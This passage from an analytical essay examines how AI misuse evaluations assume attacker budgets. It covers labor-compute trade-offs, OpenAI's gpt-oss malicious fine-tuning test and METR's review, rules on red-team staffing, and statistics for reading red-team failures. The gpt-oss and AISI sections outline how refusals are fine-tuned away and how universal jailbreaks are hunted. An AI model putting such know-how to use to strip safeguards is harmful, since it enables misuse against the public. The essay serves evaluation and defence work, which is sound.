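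In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings "inconclusive". They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) had also proposed randomising compute budgets. Because such experiments are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

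The survey would cost little, but doubling labor is probably too small a change to reveal the elasticity. In the table above, doubling labor raises output by 46% at elasticity 2 and by 33% at elasticity 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the labor raises output by 333% and 82%, respectively. That difference is much easier to recognize, although managers will have less experience of such a large change.

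Cunningham and colleagues also calculate whether AI progress could currently sustain its own acceleration. They conclude that it could if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raised research productivity by at least 15%, and they put the recent gain at about 9%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose". They have no firm estimate of how easily compute and labor replace each other (the elasticity of substitution), which affects how fast the productivity gain would shrink if experiments became the bottleneck.

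### From laboratories to small projects

Even a good estimate for AI laboratories might not hold for one or two people modifying a published model, partly because the mix of inputs is very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In the invented fine-tuning project, labor made up 90% of the cost ($13,200 of $14,696).

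The reason for Whitfill and Wu's low estimate also mostly doesn't apply to an attacker. Experiments at a laboratory get more expensive as its best model grows, but an attacker working on one published model can keep running full-size tests at the same price. In the invented project, the longest run took only 224 GPU-hours and cost $448. This suggests compute could replace labor more easily in a small project than in a laboratory.

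Small teams depend more on particular people, though. Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as equal, which may be a reasonable simplification for a company with hundreds of researchers. If a two-person team loses half its labor, it may lose the only person who can recognise a bad answer. More training runs would not have revealed the scoring errors that the security specialist caught in the effort log.

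The elasticity is probably high for choosing settings and low for checking domain-specific answers. A single number for the whole project would therefore be an average that changes with the mix of work. It also can't apply to people below the skill floor, since an hour of their labor may contribute nothing however much compute they have.

### Measuring improvements in compute

An older approach measures the benefit of elicitation in compute and leaves labor out. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the "compute-equivalent gain". Start with a model trained using an amount of compute $C$, and measure its performance after adding an improvement such as a new tool. Then estimate $C'$, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. The gain is

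$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

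Davidson and colleagues found that most of the improvements they reviewed had a gain above 5, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They used results from other papers rather than running their own experiments, and they have little confidence in the individual figures. A gain on one test also doesn't necessarily carry over to others. For example, giving a model a calculator doesn't make it better at history.

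"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" explicitly does not estimate human labor, and one of its examples shows how large that labor can be. Researchers improved a model's mathematics by training a second model to check each step of its reasoning, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. The fine-tuning used about 0.001% of the original training compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds each, that would take over 1,100 person-hours. An evaluator who looked only at compute would have concluded that almost anyone could make this improvement.

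In later work, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. They also cite evidence that progress depends on scale, with methods for initial training improving about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. A gain measured at one model size may therefore not hold at another, which is one more reason not to apply figures from large laboratories to small projects.

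METR's NanoGPT study has since added labor to the comparison. It prices human work, AI model use and compute for experiments in dollars, and looks for the budget at which people start to achieve more than AI agents working alone. For the six models tested, that budget was between $0 and about $3,000. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, so a cheaper worker would have reduced the total cost only a little.

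### Elicitation with more compute and the same labor

Wei and colleagues had an open model improve its own performance on hacking exercises through several automatic methods, with no outside help and a small compute budget of 8 GPU-hours. Its score on exercises from a contest for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

At $2 a GPU-hour, the compute would cost $16, as much as 16 minutes of skilled labor at $60 an hour. Wei and colleagues don't count the time they spent designing the methods, which must have been worth far more than that. Hacking exercises also suit this approach unusually well, because a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. In biology, where checking an answer may require lab work, the same compute would probably replace much less labor. Even on the hacking exercises, each round of attempts helped less than the one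 before.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, held the human work nearly constant and varied the compute a model could use while answering. It used one simple scaffold for all the main tests and allowed ten to a thousand times as much compute as such tests usually do. Scores rose substantially in areas including cybersecurity and mathematics but less on some other tests. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones at large compute budgets.

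McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at high compute show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and results at low compute show what weaker attackers could. That seems right for weaker attackers, but well-resourced attackers can usually hire people too, so a curve that varies only compute will tend to understate what they can do. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

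The curve can understate the hours needed by attackers who have to check the model's answers themselves. In half of the main runs, and in all the cybersecurity ones, software gave the model automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, so no person had to spend time on this.

Kwa and colleagues also found that more than 80% of their successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a human professional would have charged for the same task. An attacker could therefore pay for the compute to run several more attempts and still spend less than hiring a professional would cost.

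No published study appears to have varied human effort and compute independently in elicitation. A small study of this kind would need four groups of similar teams working on the same model, one group for each combination of 40 or 160 person-hours and 200 or 2,000 GPU-hours. If the extra compute helped the teams with 160 person-hours much more than those with 40, the evaluator would know that the extra compute needs labor to be useful. Each group would need several teams to average out differences in individual speed.

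### Stating a joint budget

Until someone runs that experiment, an evaluator can avoid assuming an elasticity by writing the budget as a set of allowed pairs of labor and compute. Let $\ell(m)$ be the person-hours that the modifications $m$ take and $k(m)$ the GPU-hours. With $B$ as the set of allowed pairs, the earlier condition for a capability to be within reach becomes

$$\max_{m:\;(\ell(m),\,k(m))\in B} S_C\big(m(M)\big)\;\ge\; s.$$

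The simplest set of labor and compute combinations caps each input separately. The unpaid OC2 attacker described earlier, for example, has up to 160 person-hours and up to 5,000 GPU-hours. More of either input never lowers an attacker's best score, so one thorough test with both at their maximum covers the whole set.

If that attacker's $10,000 also has to cover labor, the allowed pairs at the same invented prices satisfy

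$$60\,L+2\,C\le 10{,}000,$$

with $L$ now in person-hours and $C$ in GPU-hours, and $L$ still no more than 160. No single test covers this set. The first three rows of the next table spend the same money in different ways, and the last row is the attacker who works for nothing. The outputs come from the formula above, with the same units and equal weights.

| Person-hours | GPU-hours | Output at elasticity 2 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 0.5 |
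|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 200 | 43 | 32 | 18 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 80 | 79 | 77 |
| 40 | 3,800 | 88 | 69 | 44 |
| 160 | 5,000 | 167 | 158 | 143 |

An evaluator who tested only the first pair would underestimate this attacker, who could get two to four times as far by working fewer hours and renting more GPUs. Which of the three pairs is best depends on the elasticity, but the middle pair does fairly well in every column. So an evaluator who can run only one test should probably choose a balanced pair, and one who can run three should add one pair with more labor and one with more compute.

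The pairs must also be achievable in the time the attacker has. One GPU would take 83 days to provide 2,000 GPU-hours, so an attacker with four weeks needs at least three GPUs running almost without a break. Each set should state whose hours it counts, with separate limits for ML engineers and domain experts if a team has both.

The compute entry also needs to specify whether it covers only preparing the model or also using it in an attack, a distinction that Wei and colleagues make. Someone who fine-tunes a model once may then run it thousands of times. The entry also needs to date the methods that the attacker may use, as the starting point of an attacker profile does.

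## What does the staffing of a red team assume about the attacker?

If a red team (people engaged to act as attackers to test a model or its safeguards) spends three weeks on a model and fails to reach a dangerous level, the failure is evidence about attackers with similar skills, hours, tools and compute, but much weaker evidence about attackers with more. The implied budget of a test is the attacker skill, time and resources it covers, given who ran it and for how long, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

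### Working out the implied budget

A reader can sometimes reconstruct the implied budget from a report's authors, dates and methods. The reader first lists the people who carried out the attacks, with each person's ML and domain expertise, and leaves out those who only gave feedback. The total hours are the number of people times days times hours per day, minus any time spent on work an attacker would skip. The reader also records the compute, tools, access and test date, as in an attacker profile, and the methods, because a team that only wrote prompts has shown nothing about fine-tuning.

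Suppose a developer reports that four engineers spent 14 working days on a new model and could not get it to reach the level of concern in either biology or hacking. Suppose also that the developer's records show how the engineers divided their time.

| Work | Person-hours |
|---|---|
| Four engineers, 14 days of eight hours | 448 |
| Minus reports for managers and reviewers | 64 |
| Minus building and debugging the tests | 96 |
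| Left for elicitation | 288 |
| Half of that, on hacking | 144 |

The hacking result therefore covers 144 person-hours of work, slightly less than one engineer would do in four weeks. A reader who knew only that four engineers had 14 days could conclude that they spent at most 448 person-hours. None of the four was a security specialist, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who is one, or an engineer who works with one.

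Good tools raise the number of outsider hours that a test covers. If the team used internal training software, and an outsider would need 60 hours to get public software to do the same job, the outsider would need 204 hours in total to repeat the team's work on hacking. The test then covers outsiders with up to about that much time, provided that public software can do the job.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

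The gpt-oss study, which Wallace and colleagues published on August 5, 2025, is a good example because it describes the attacker they had in mind. Before OpenAI released the weights, they modified the larger of the two gpt-oss models to see how dangerous they could make it. The results contributed to the decision to release.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning knowledge, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's attempts and reinforces the better ones), the ability to collect data on the harmful subject, and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars. This attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch but can do a lot of further training on a published one. To simulate such an attack, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training techniques and the system that trains its reasoning models.

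After refusal removal, the modified model declined close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Capability training was less effective. Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On one of the main biology tests it scored one point above o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold, and it scored below o3 on the others. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model on average did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

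In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most of the trained model's failures had little to do with security and happened because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on good approaches too early. Three other elicitation methods added no more than four percentage points.

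An attacker can also simply retry. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They fitted a curve in which the share solved after $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for similarity between attempts. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. With an invented $p$ of 20%, seven independent attempts would be enough to reach 75%, but with an $\alpha$ of about 0.31 it takes roughly 367, because a model that fails a challenge once tends to fail it again. The estimate extrapolates from far fewer attempts, and they call it naive.

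An adversary who spent $1 million of compute on a single target could pay about $2,700 for each of the 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues accept that so many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who works offline, for example by searching public source code for weaknesses. They expect that having to make that many would deter someone who must stay unnoticed on a live system. The 75% score may therefore be achievable offline within the budget they assumed, although they don't treat it as proof of a "High" capability.

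They also list reasons why their results may understate what the model could do. Their datasets were small and left out some skills, with many cryptography challenges but no previously unknown flaws from real software. Their scaffolds were basic. They did not continue the first stage of training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have added knowledge. Since they didn't modify the competing open models, the comparison probably underrates those models.

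The next table fits the study to the attacker profile described earlier.

| Entry | Assumed adversary | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| ML expertise | Able to do substantial further training, but not to train such a model from scratch | Researchers who had OpenAI's best internal methods |
| Domain expertise | Able to collect data in the field of harm | Biology data built with a specialist firm, and a designer of cybersecurity tests |
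| People | Not stated | Five authors, and six others whom they thank for help with training or testing |
| Working time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compute | Seven figures in dollars | Not stated |
| Equipment | Strong training infrastructure | OpenAI's own training system |
| Access | Published weights | A nearly final version of the weights |
| Starting point | Not stated | Internal datasets, and other OpenAI models that helped to make training data |

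Without reported hours, the possible range of labor is wide. The test used 400 person-hours if the five authors each spent two weeks on the attack, and 3,520 if all eleven people each spent two months. Neither total includes the work OpenAI's staff had already put into the training system. The team's compute spending is also unknown, because the seven-figure budget applies only to the imagined adversary.

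### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. METR, which published its account in October 2025, made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One of the six was to state what the study assumed about compute, ML expertise and access to data "for low-resource actors".

OpenAI answered with the description of the adversary above, and METR counts the recommendation as implemented. But an attacker with a seven-figure compute budget is not a low-resource actor. The study has no comparable information about, say, a student with a few thousand dollars. A test against the stronger attacker also covers the weaker one if the stronger one fails, but OpenAI's team partly succeeded. It removed the refusals and raised the biology scores, and it would be useful to know how much of this a student could have done.

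OpenAI's guidelines also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. This limit applied to each recommendation rather than to the whole attack, and it didn't specify how many people would do the work. But it excluded any single improvement that needed, for example, six weeks of data collection by virologists, even though someone who downloads the weights can spend that long.

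According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on further tests, and one of the remaining four. The ninth may be the urgent recommendation to set clear criteria for "High" capability, which METR classes as only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. In terms of capability under a budget, the study describes part of $B$ but does not publish $s$, so outsiders can't check how close the modified model came to the thresholds.

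METR conducted the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI read METR's account of it before publication. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request but says it did not change its conclusions.

### Which attacker does this resemble?

No single RAND level matches the adversary assumed in the gpt-oss study on budget, staff and information security skill. The adversary's budget is above most of the range for OC3, where the whole operation costs up to $1 million, and within the range for OC4, which allows up to $10 million. But OC4 has a hundred specialists for a year, and nothing in the study suggests more than a small team. The adversary's information security skill may be below even OC1, since anyone can get published weights without breaking in anywhere. The nearest real example is probably a small company or a modest state programme.

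OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, however, concerns the novice who uses the model, whereas the adversary in the study modifies it. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their datasets required expertise that a novice probably lacks, which helps them estimate an upper limit on the risk from novices. This is a good argument about a novice who works alone, because if OpenAI's researchers could not make the model dangerous enough, he won't either. It is weaker for a novice who downloads a model that somebody else has modified, because that person may have spent more than OpenAI did. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights, and notes that the threat model left this case out.

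### How a laboratory team differs from an attacker

A developer's staff can do things that few attackers can. OpenAI's team had a training system that an outsider would have to build or do without, and the team used an unreleased precursor of o3 to produce some of its training examples.

Inside knowledge also saves time, and outside testers sometimes get it too. OpenAI describes preparing AISI, the British institute, to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a class of harmful requests. AISI's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. It received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the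 team could study the others separately. Ordinary attackers have to learn all this by trial and error, if they can learn it at all, so an hour of AISI's work on such a system could achieve as much as many hours of theirs.

In other ways the attacker has an advantage over a laboratory's red team. The attacker needs only one capability, while the team has to cover several. The gpt-oss team split its effort between biology and cybersecurity, and the company's staff soon have another model to test.

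Deadlines make this worse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, Zvi complains that developers now release models a month or two apart and that outside testers get only days. Three evaluators with five working days can put in 120 person-hours, and they will spend some of those getting their software to run. People who want to misuse the model can start on release day and continue until a better model replaces it.

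Recruitment is harder to quantify. AI laboratories hire mostly from machine learning, and can recruit only virologists and chemists who can pass a background check and are willing to sign a contract. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the knowledge needed to assess some risks may be closely guarded, and that a developer may not have access to anyone with that knowledge. A state with an old weapons programme may employ several such people. The guidance also notes that imitating an attacker realistically can be too dangerous or unethical. A red team can't make a pathogen to test the model's advice, so it relies on substitutes such as questions about harmless protocols.

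Wallace and colleagues concentrated on reinforcement learning and looked only briefly at other kinds of fine-tuning and at scaffolds. That may well have been the best choice for people with OpenAI's training system, but one team can follow up only a few ideas, while many attackers between them can follow up hundreds. Suppose one team in twenty would think of a successful approach. A single red team would then miss it 95% of the time, but at least one of fifty independent attackers would find it about 92% of the time.

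These differences don't cancel out, and which of them matter depends on the result. If a laboratory team fails, its better tools and inside knowledge make the failure more reassuring, while its short deadline and narrow choice of methods make it less so. If the team succeeds, the deadline hardly matters, and the question is whether an outsider without its advantages could have done the same. The clearest success in the gpt-oss study was removing refusals, and tools can't explain much of it, since outsiders had already removed refusals from many other open models.

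### Official rules on evaluators

Two official documents set out who should be on a red team and how much time they should have. The first is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released it on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which includes an appendix on model evaluations. The second is voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now in a second draft dated January 2025. NIST, the institute's parent agency, took public comments on that draft until March 2025.

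| | EU Code of Practice | US draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk. Examples include a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work | Ability to succeed at the task, including domain expertise. Also independence, varied perspectives and no conflicting incentives |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for example at least 20 business days | Compare the team's time with the attacker's |
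| Matching the attacker | At least equal the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers | Compare expertise and resources, and make up for any gap |
| Other resources | Adequate compute, staff, engineering support and access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards | At least as much information about the model as an attacker would have |

Both documents go beyond requiring thorough elicitation by tying the test to the attacker, but neither fixes the numbers. Twenty business days give each evaluator 160 hours, the same as "a competent ML engineer with four weeks", except that the evaluators also have to build and analyse their tests in that time. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators there should be, so one person with 160 hours and ten people with 1,600 could both follow its example.

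Twenty days of testing is too short to represent a strong attacker. If the attacker is a group of five engineers who each work 2,000 hours over a year, they have 10,000 hours in total. A red team would need 63 people to supply as many hours in 20 business days, and they still could not run a long series of training experiments one after another. The Code can avoid a contradiction because it says "at least 20", calls the period suitable for "most" risks, and asks evaluators to match abilities rather than hours. But a developer in a hurry will find it much easier to show that the evaluators had 20 days than that they matched a state's abilities.

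The qualifications have a similar weakness. They concern the risk being tested, so a biologist with three years in biosecurity meets them without ever having fine-tuned a model. The Code does ask for technical expertise in the team as a whole, but someone can have plenty of experience running standard tests and very little modifying models. Testing what an attacker could do with published weights takes experience modifying models.

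The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that hires outsiders may rely on their assurance that they have enough staff. Even if that assurance is honest, a reader may learn nothing from it about the implied budget.

The American draft is more useful on this point. It asks developers to record each red team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. It also suggests ways to make up for a gap that the developer can't close, such as giving the team more access than an attacker would have or splitting a hard task into parts. This works well when the team is short of time, since a team that starts with a version of the model without refusals saves the hours it would have spent removing them. It works badly for missing expertise, because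 no amount of access will help a team without a virologist recognise a wrong answer about viruses.

### What system cards report

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the Code's requirements. It lists the Code's examples of suitable measures: computing time while the model answers, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompting. A developer could report all six methods without saying who applied them or for how long.

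OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists attempts to talk it into giving harmful help "as a function of attacker budget", where the budget is a number of attempts. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a reasonable way to compare two models that face the same attackers, but converting the budget into person-hours would require knowing how long an attempt takes and how long somebody needed to work out what to try.

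The card also reports how many experts helped to determine what the test scores mean. Twelve biologists with PhDs set the human baseline for one test, and 14 outside experts answered a survey that helped OpenAI choose provisional thresholds for three others. These counts don't measure how much effort went into raising the scores.

*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that two experts did the red-teaming for chemical risks, but doesn't give their person-hours. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes attackers by their expertise. It considers the model's help limited for people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. This is the right distinction, but it would be more informative if Anthropic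 also gave hours of labor for each group.

None of these figures gives a reader the implied budget. A developer could state it in one sentence, such as "Two ML engineers and a virologist spent 300 person-hours over five weeks, with 4,000 GPU-hours, internal training software and a version of the model without refusals." Publishing such a total without describing the methods seems to carry little risk, though a developer might object that attackers would learn how much effort has already failed. Where the risk is more serious, the American draft allows a developer to share the details with national security authorities alone.

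### Very small budgets in academic tests

Academic researchers have also tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and an objection to this work is that they test their defences against tiny attacks. A typical example is one pass of fine-tuning over 10,000 examples. Some rough arithmetic shows how little that is. If each example has 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the attack uses 5 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 7 billion weights needs

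$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times(5\times10^{6})\approx 2\times10^{17}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains 150 trillion operations a second would finish in under 25 minutes, which costs less than a dollar at $2 an hour.

The people who tinker with open models could together spend $1 million or more on removing a defence, and a state could spend 1% to 10% of what the model cost to train. On this view, withstanding a one-dollar attack is very weak evidence that a defence works, and nobody has a promising way to stop the best-funded attackers from fine-tuning a model whose weights they hold.

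Defenders of the research can concede that its tests are small and still argue that its goal is worthwhile. A group that can afford to train its own model from scratch doesn't need anyone else's, so a defence only has to hold against attackers with smaller budgets. If frontier models come to cost billions of dollars, and governments can trace who is training one, a defence that held against attacks costing nearly that much would be very useful. But this argument gives no reason to think that a defence tested against a one-dollar attack would hold against a thousand-dollar one.

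The objection seems right about any paper that claims its model "resists fine-tuning" without saying how much fine-tuning. It is weaker against a paper that states the attacker's budget, because a defense that stops only casual attackers may still be worth having if it is easy to add. Researchers could also raise the budget until the defense fails and report the budget at which it failed. That budget should include labor, because a defense that survives a long fine-tuning run with one set of settings can fail after an engineer spends two days trying others.

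## What does a red team's result say about an attacker with other skills or more time?

Suppose a red team has worked for 3,000 hours without defeating a model's safeguards. The developer still has to judge whether an attacker who works faster, or who has a year to spend, would succeed. Computer security researchers worked on much the same problem in the 1990s, using a method borrowed from engineers who study how often machines fail.

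### Effort to the next breach

Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by how long it is likely to run before it fails. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed describing security in the same way. Security ratings at the time graded the protections built into a system, but an owner couldn't use them to work out how likely the system was to survive an attack.

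Calendar time is a poor measure here, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which covers working time, money, experience and ability. It can include practice on a different system, or a bribe, which takes almost no time at all. If $E$ is the effort up to the next breach, the system's security is the probability that it survives an effort of $e$:

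$$R(e)=P(E>e).$$

For an AI model, a breach could mean that an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, or that a modified model first reaches the dangerous score $s$. Elicitation fits the idea of a breach less neatly than breaking in does, because it raises a score gradually. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a case in which two weeks of work on a model's scaffold raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Littlewood and colleagues allowed for this kind of partial progress. Someone who has tried 900 of a system's 1,000 possible passwords without getting in has still made progress, because another attacker might pay for the list of failed guesses.

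They did not settle how to combine hours, money and skill into a single number. Attack potential and expert-equivalent hours are other attempts to do this.

### Experiments with student attackers

Some of the same researchers then ran a pilot experiment to see whether it was possible to collect data on effort. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) let students attack a network of 22 workstations while other people were using it. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. Each attacker had an ordinary user account. An experimenter monitored the attacks, and the students reported what they did and why.

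Olovsson and colleagues deliberately used similar attackers because they didn't know how to include expertise in the measure of effort. That was sensible for a pilot, but such an experiment can only show how many hours one sort of person needs. It gives no way to convert those hours into the hours another sort would need.

In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) recorded undergraduates' attacks on a distributed computer system and suggested that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck. In the standard attack phase, they are considerably more likely. In the innovative attack phase, they become less likely again, presumably because the attacker has used up the standard methods and has to invent new ones.

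*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reports that the times between breaches in the standard phase were exponentially distributed, as one would expect if the chance of success in each hour stayed the same however long the attacker had already been working. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* is more cautious, saying that a statistical test makes an exponential distribution "not improbable". Other distributions might well have passed the same test.

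Even the average effort per breach is uncertain. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) takes from Jonsson's experiments a figure of about four hours per breach for a pair of attackers, but McQueen and colleagues could not tell whether this meant four person-hours in total or four for each attacker.

### What 3,000 hours without success rule out

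The student data suggest a very simple model, in which an attacker has the same chance of success, $k$, in every hour of work. Divide $H$ hours into $n$ short intervals. The attacker fails in any one of them with probability $1-kH/n$, and in all of them with probability $(1-kH/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-kH}$ as the intervals get shorter. So

$$P(\text{success within } H \text{ hours})=1-e^{-kH}.$$

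If the students needed eight person-hours on average, $k$ is 1/8, and a student had a 63% chance of a breach in an eight-hour day. A student who had failed all day would still have needed another eight hours on average, because in this model past failures don't change the chance of a breach.

When a red team fails for $T$ hours, we can rule out large values of its hourly success rate $k$. The probability of failing for the whole time is $e^{-kT}$, which is below 5% if $k$ is greater than $\ln 20/T$. The 95% upper bound on $k$ is therefore $\ln 20/T$, or about $3/T$. For 3,000 hours, the bound is 0.001, or an average of one success per thousand hours.

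An attacker who works $q$ times as fast as the team has a chance of $1-e^{-qkH}$, so tripling the speed has the same effect as tripling the hours. The "upper bound" column below uses $k=0.001$.

| Attacker | Hours at the team's speed | Upper bound | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, as fast as the team, 100 hours | 100 | 10% | 3% |
| One, three times as fast, 100 hours | 300 | 26% | 9% |
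| One, as fast as the team, 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 63% | 25% |
| A hundred, as fast as the team, 100 hours each | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 77% |

The upper bound comes from the highest rate that is still compatible with the team's failure. It is not the most likely value. The last column gives a less pessimistic number, using an approach that Littlewood and colleagues favour, which treats probability as a degree of belief. Assume that all values of $k$ were equally plausible before the test. After $T$ hours of failure, the chance of success within $H$ hours at the team's speed, averaged over the values of $k$ in proportion to how plausible they now are, is

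$$\int_0^\infty \left(1-e^{-kH}\right)Te^{-kT}\,dk=\frac{H}{T+H}.$$

The starting assumption is debatable, since someone who has watched safeguards fail before would give more weight to high values of $k$.

The bottom row gives the chance that at least one of a hundred attackers succeeds, and its bound is uninformative because it is close to 100%. To lower it to 5%, the red team would have to work about 585,000 hours without success, which is nearly 300 people working for a year. No developer will do that for each model. For a single attacker with 100 hours, the same 5% bound would take about 5,850 hours, which a large company could manage. A red team's failure can therefore be fairly strong evidence about one attacker but almost no evidence about everyone who might try.

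### Counting people instead of hours

Some of these results hold even if the chance of success changes from hour to hour. Suppose the 3,000 hours came from 30 people who worked 100 hours each, and that they are a random sample of the attackers the developer is worried about. If more than about 10% of such attackers could succeed in 100 hours, the chance that all 30 testers would fail is below 5%. The 10% in the top row of the table therefore holds without assuming a constant rate. But no tester worked more than 100 hours, so the 63% for an attacker with 1,000 hours depends entirely on that assumption.

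If three people had worked 1,000 hours each, counting people would give an upper bound of 63% for an attacker with 1,000 hours. The 10% bound for an attacker with 100 hours would then depend on assuming a constant rate.

Littlewood and colleagues noticed that the simple model treats many small attacks as equivalent to a few large ones, and asked whether that was reasonable, but had no data to answer the question. A developer studying patient attackers should have a few testers work for a long time, while many testers working briefly give better evidence about casual attackers. The report should state how the hours were divided among testers, because readers can't tell from the total alone which conclusions assume a constant rate.

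### When the constant rate misleads

An attacker who learns gets more likely to succeed with each hour. If nobody could defeat a safeguard without first studying it for 150 hours, 30 people with 100 hours each would all fail. Their combined 3,000 hours of work would not show whether one attacker with 1,000 hours could succeed. This is a serious problem for outside tests that last a few days, since the testers may never leave what Jonsson and Olovsson call the learning phase.

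Attackers also tend to try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success can fall as they go on. In that case, assuming a constant rate overestimates what extra hours will achieve. Littlewood and colleagues thought that the effects of learning and running out of ideas might roughly cancel, which would make the exponential model a fair approximation, but left this to be tested by experiment. They also doubted that a breach becomes certain with unlimited effort. If some safeguards hold against every method that people of a given skill can think of, $R(e)$ levels off above zero.

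A skill floor is an extreme case, because $k$ is zero for everyone below it. If the whole red team is below the floor, multiplying its rate by any factor still gives zero, so we can't infer anything from its failure about an attacker above the floor.

The calculation also assumes that each hour of the team's work is a fresh attempt. Thirty testers with the same training may well try the same things. At worst, 29 of them repeat what the first one did, and the 3,000 hours count as only 100. The upper bound on $k$ is then 0.03 per hour, and an attacker with 100 hours and different ideas could have up to a 95% chance of success.

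If the developer changes the safeguards during the test, the hours from before and after the change can't simply be added. A patch may close one weakness and open another, in which case only the hours since the last patch count towards $T$. New attack methods can make a result out of date even if the safeguards stay the same. For example, automated methods later defeated some safeguards that had mostly withstood long human efforts.

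Finally, one person may be far better than everyone else. Suppose that one attacker in a hundred has a 2% chance of success per hour, and that the others have no chance at all. A red team of 30 people drawn at random from this population, with 100 hours each, would fail 77% of the time, but among 1,000 attackers with 100 hours each, about nine would succeed. Applying the population's average rate of 0.0002 per hour to one randomly chosen attacker with 1,000 hours would give an 18% chance of success. The true chance is 1%, because 99 out of 100 attackers would fail however long they worked. In this case, adding attackers raises the chance of a success much more than giving each attacker more hours.

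### Skill as a larger set of options

The formula above treats skill as speed. In their model of how long an attacker would need to break into an industrial control system, McQueen and colleagues treated it mainly as the number of weaknesses a person can use. A novice and an expert who already have a working tool both take one working day on average in this model. They differ in how often they have such a tool and in how long they need without one.

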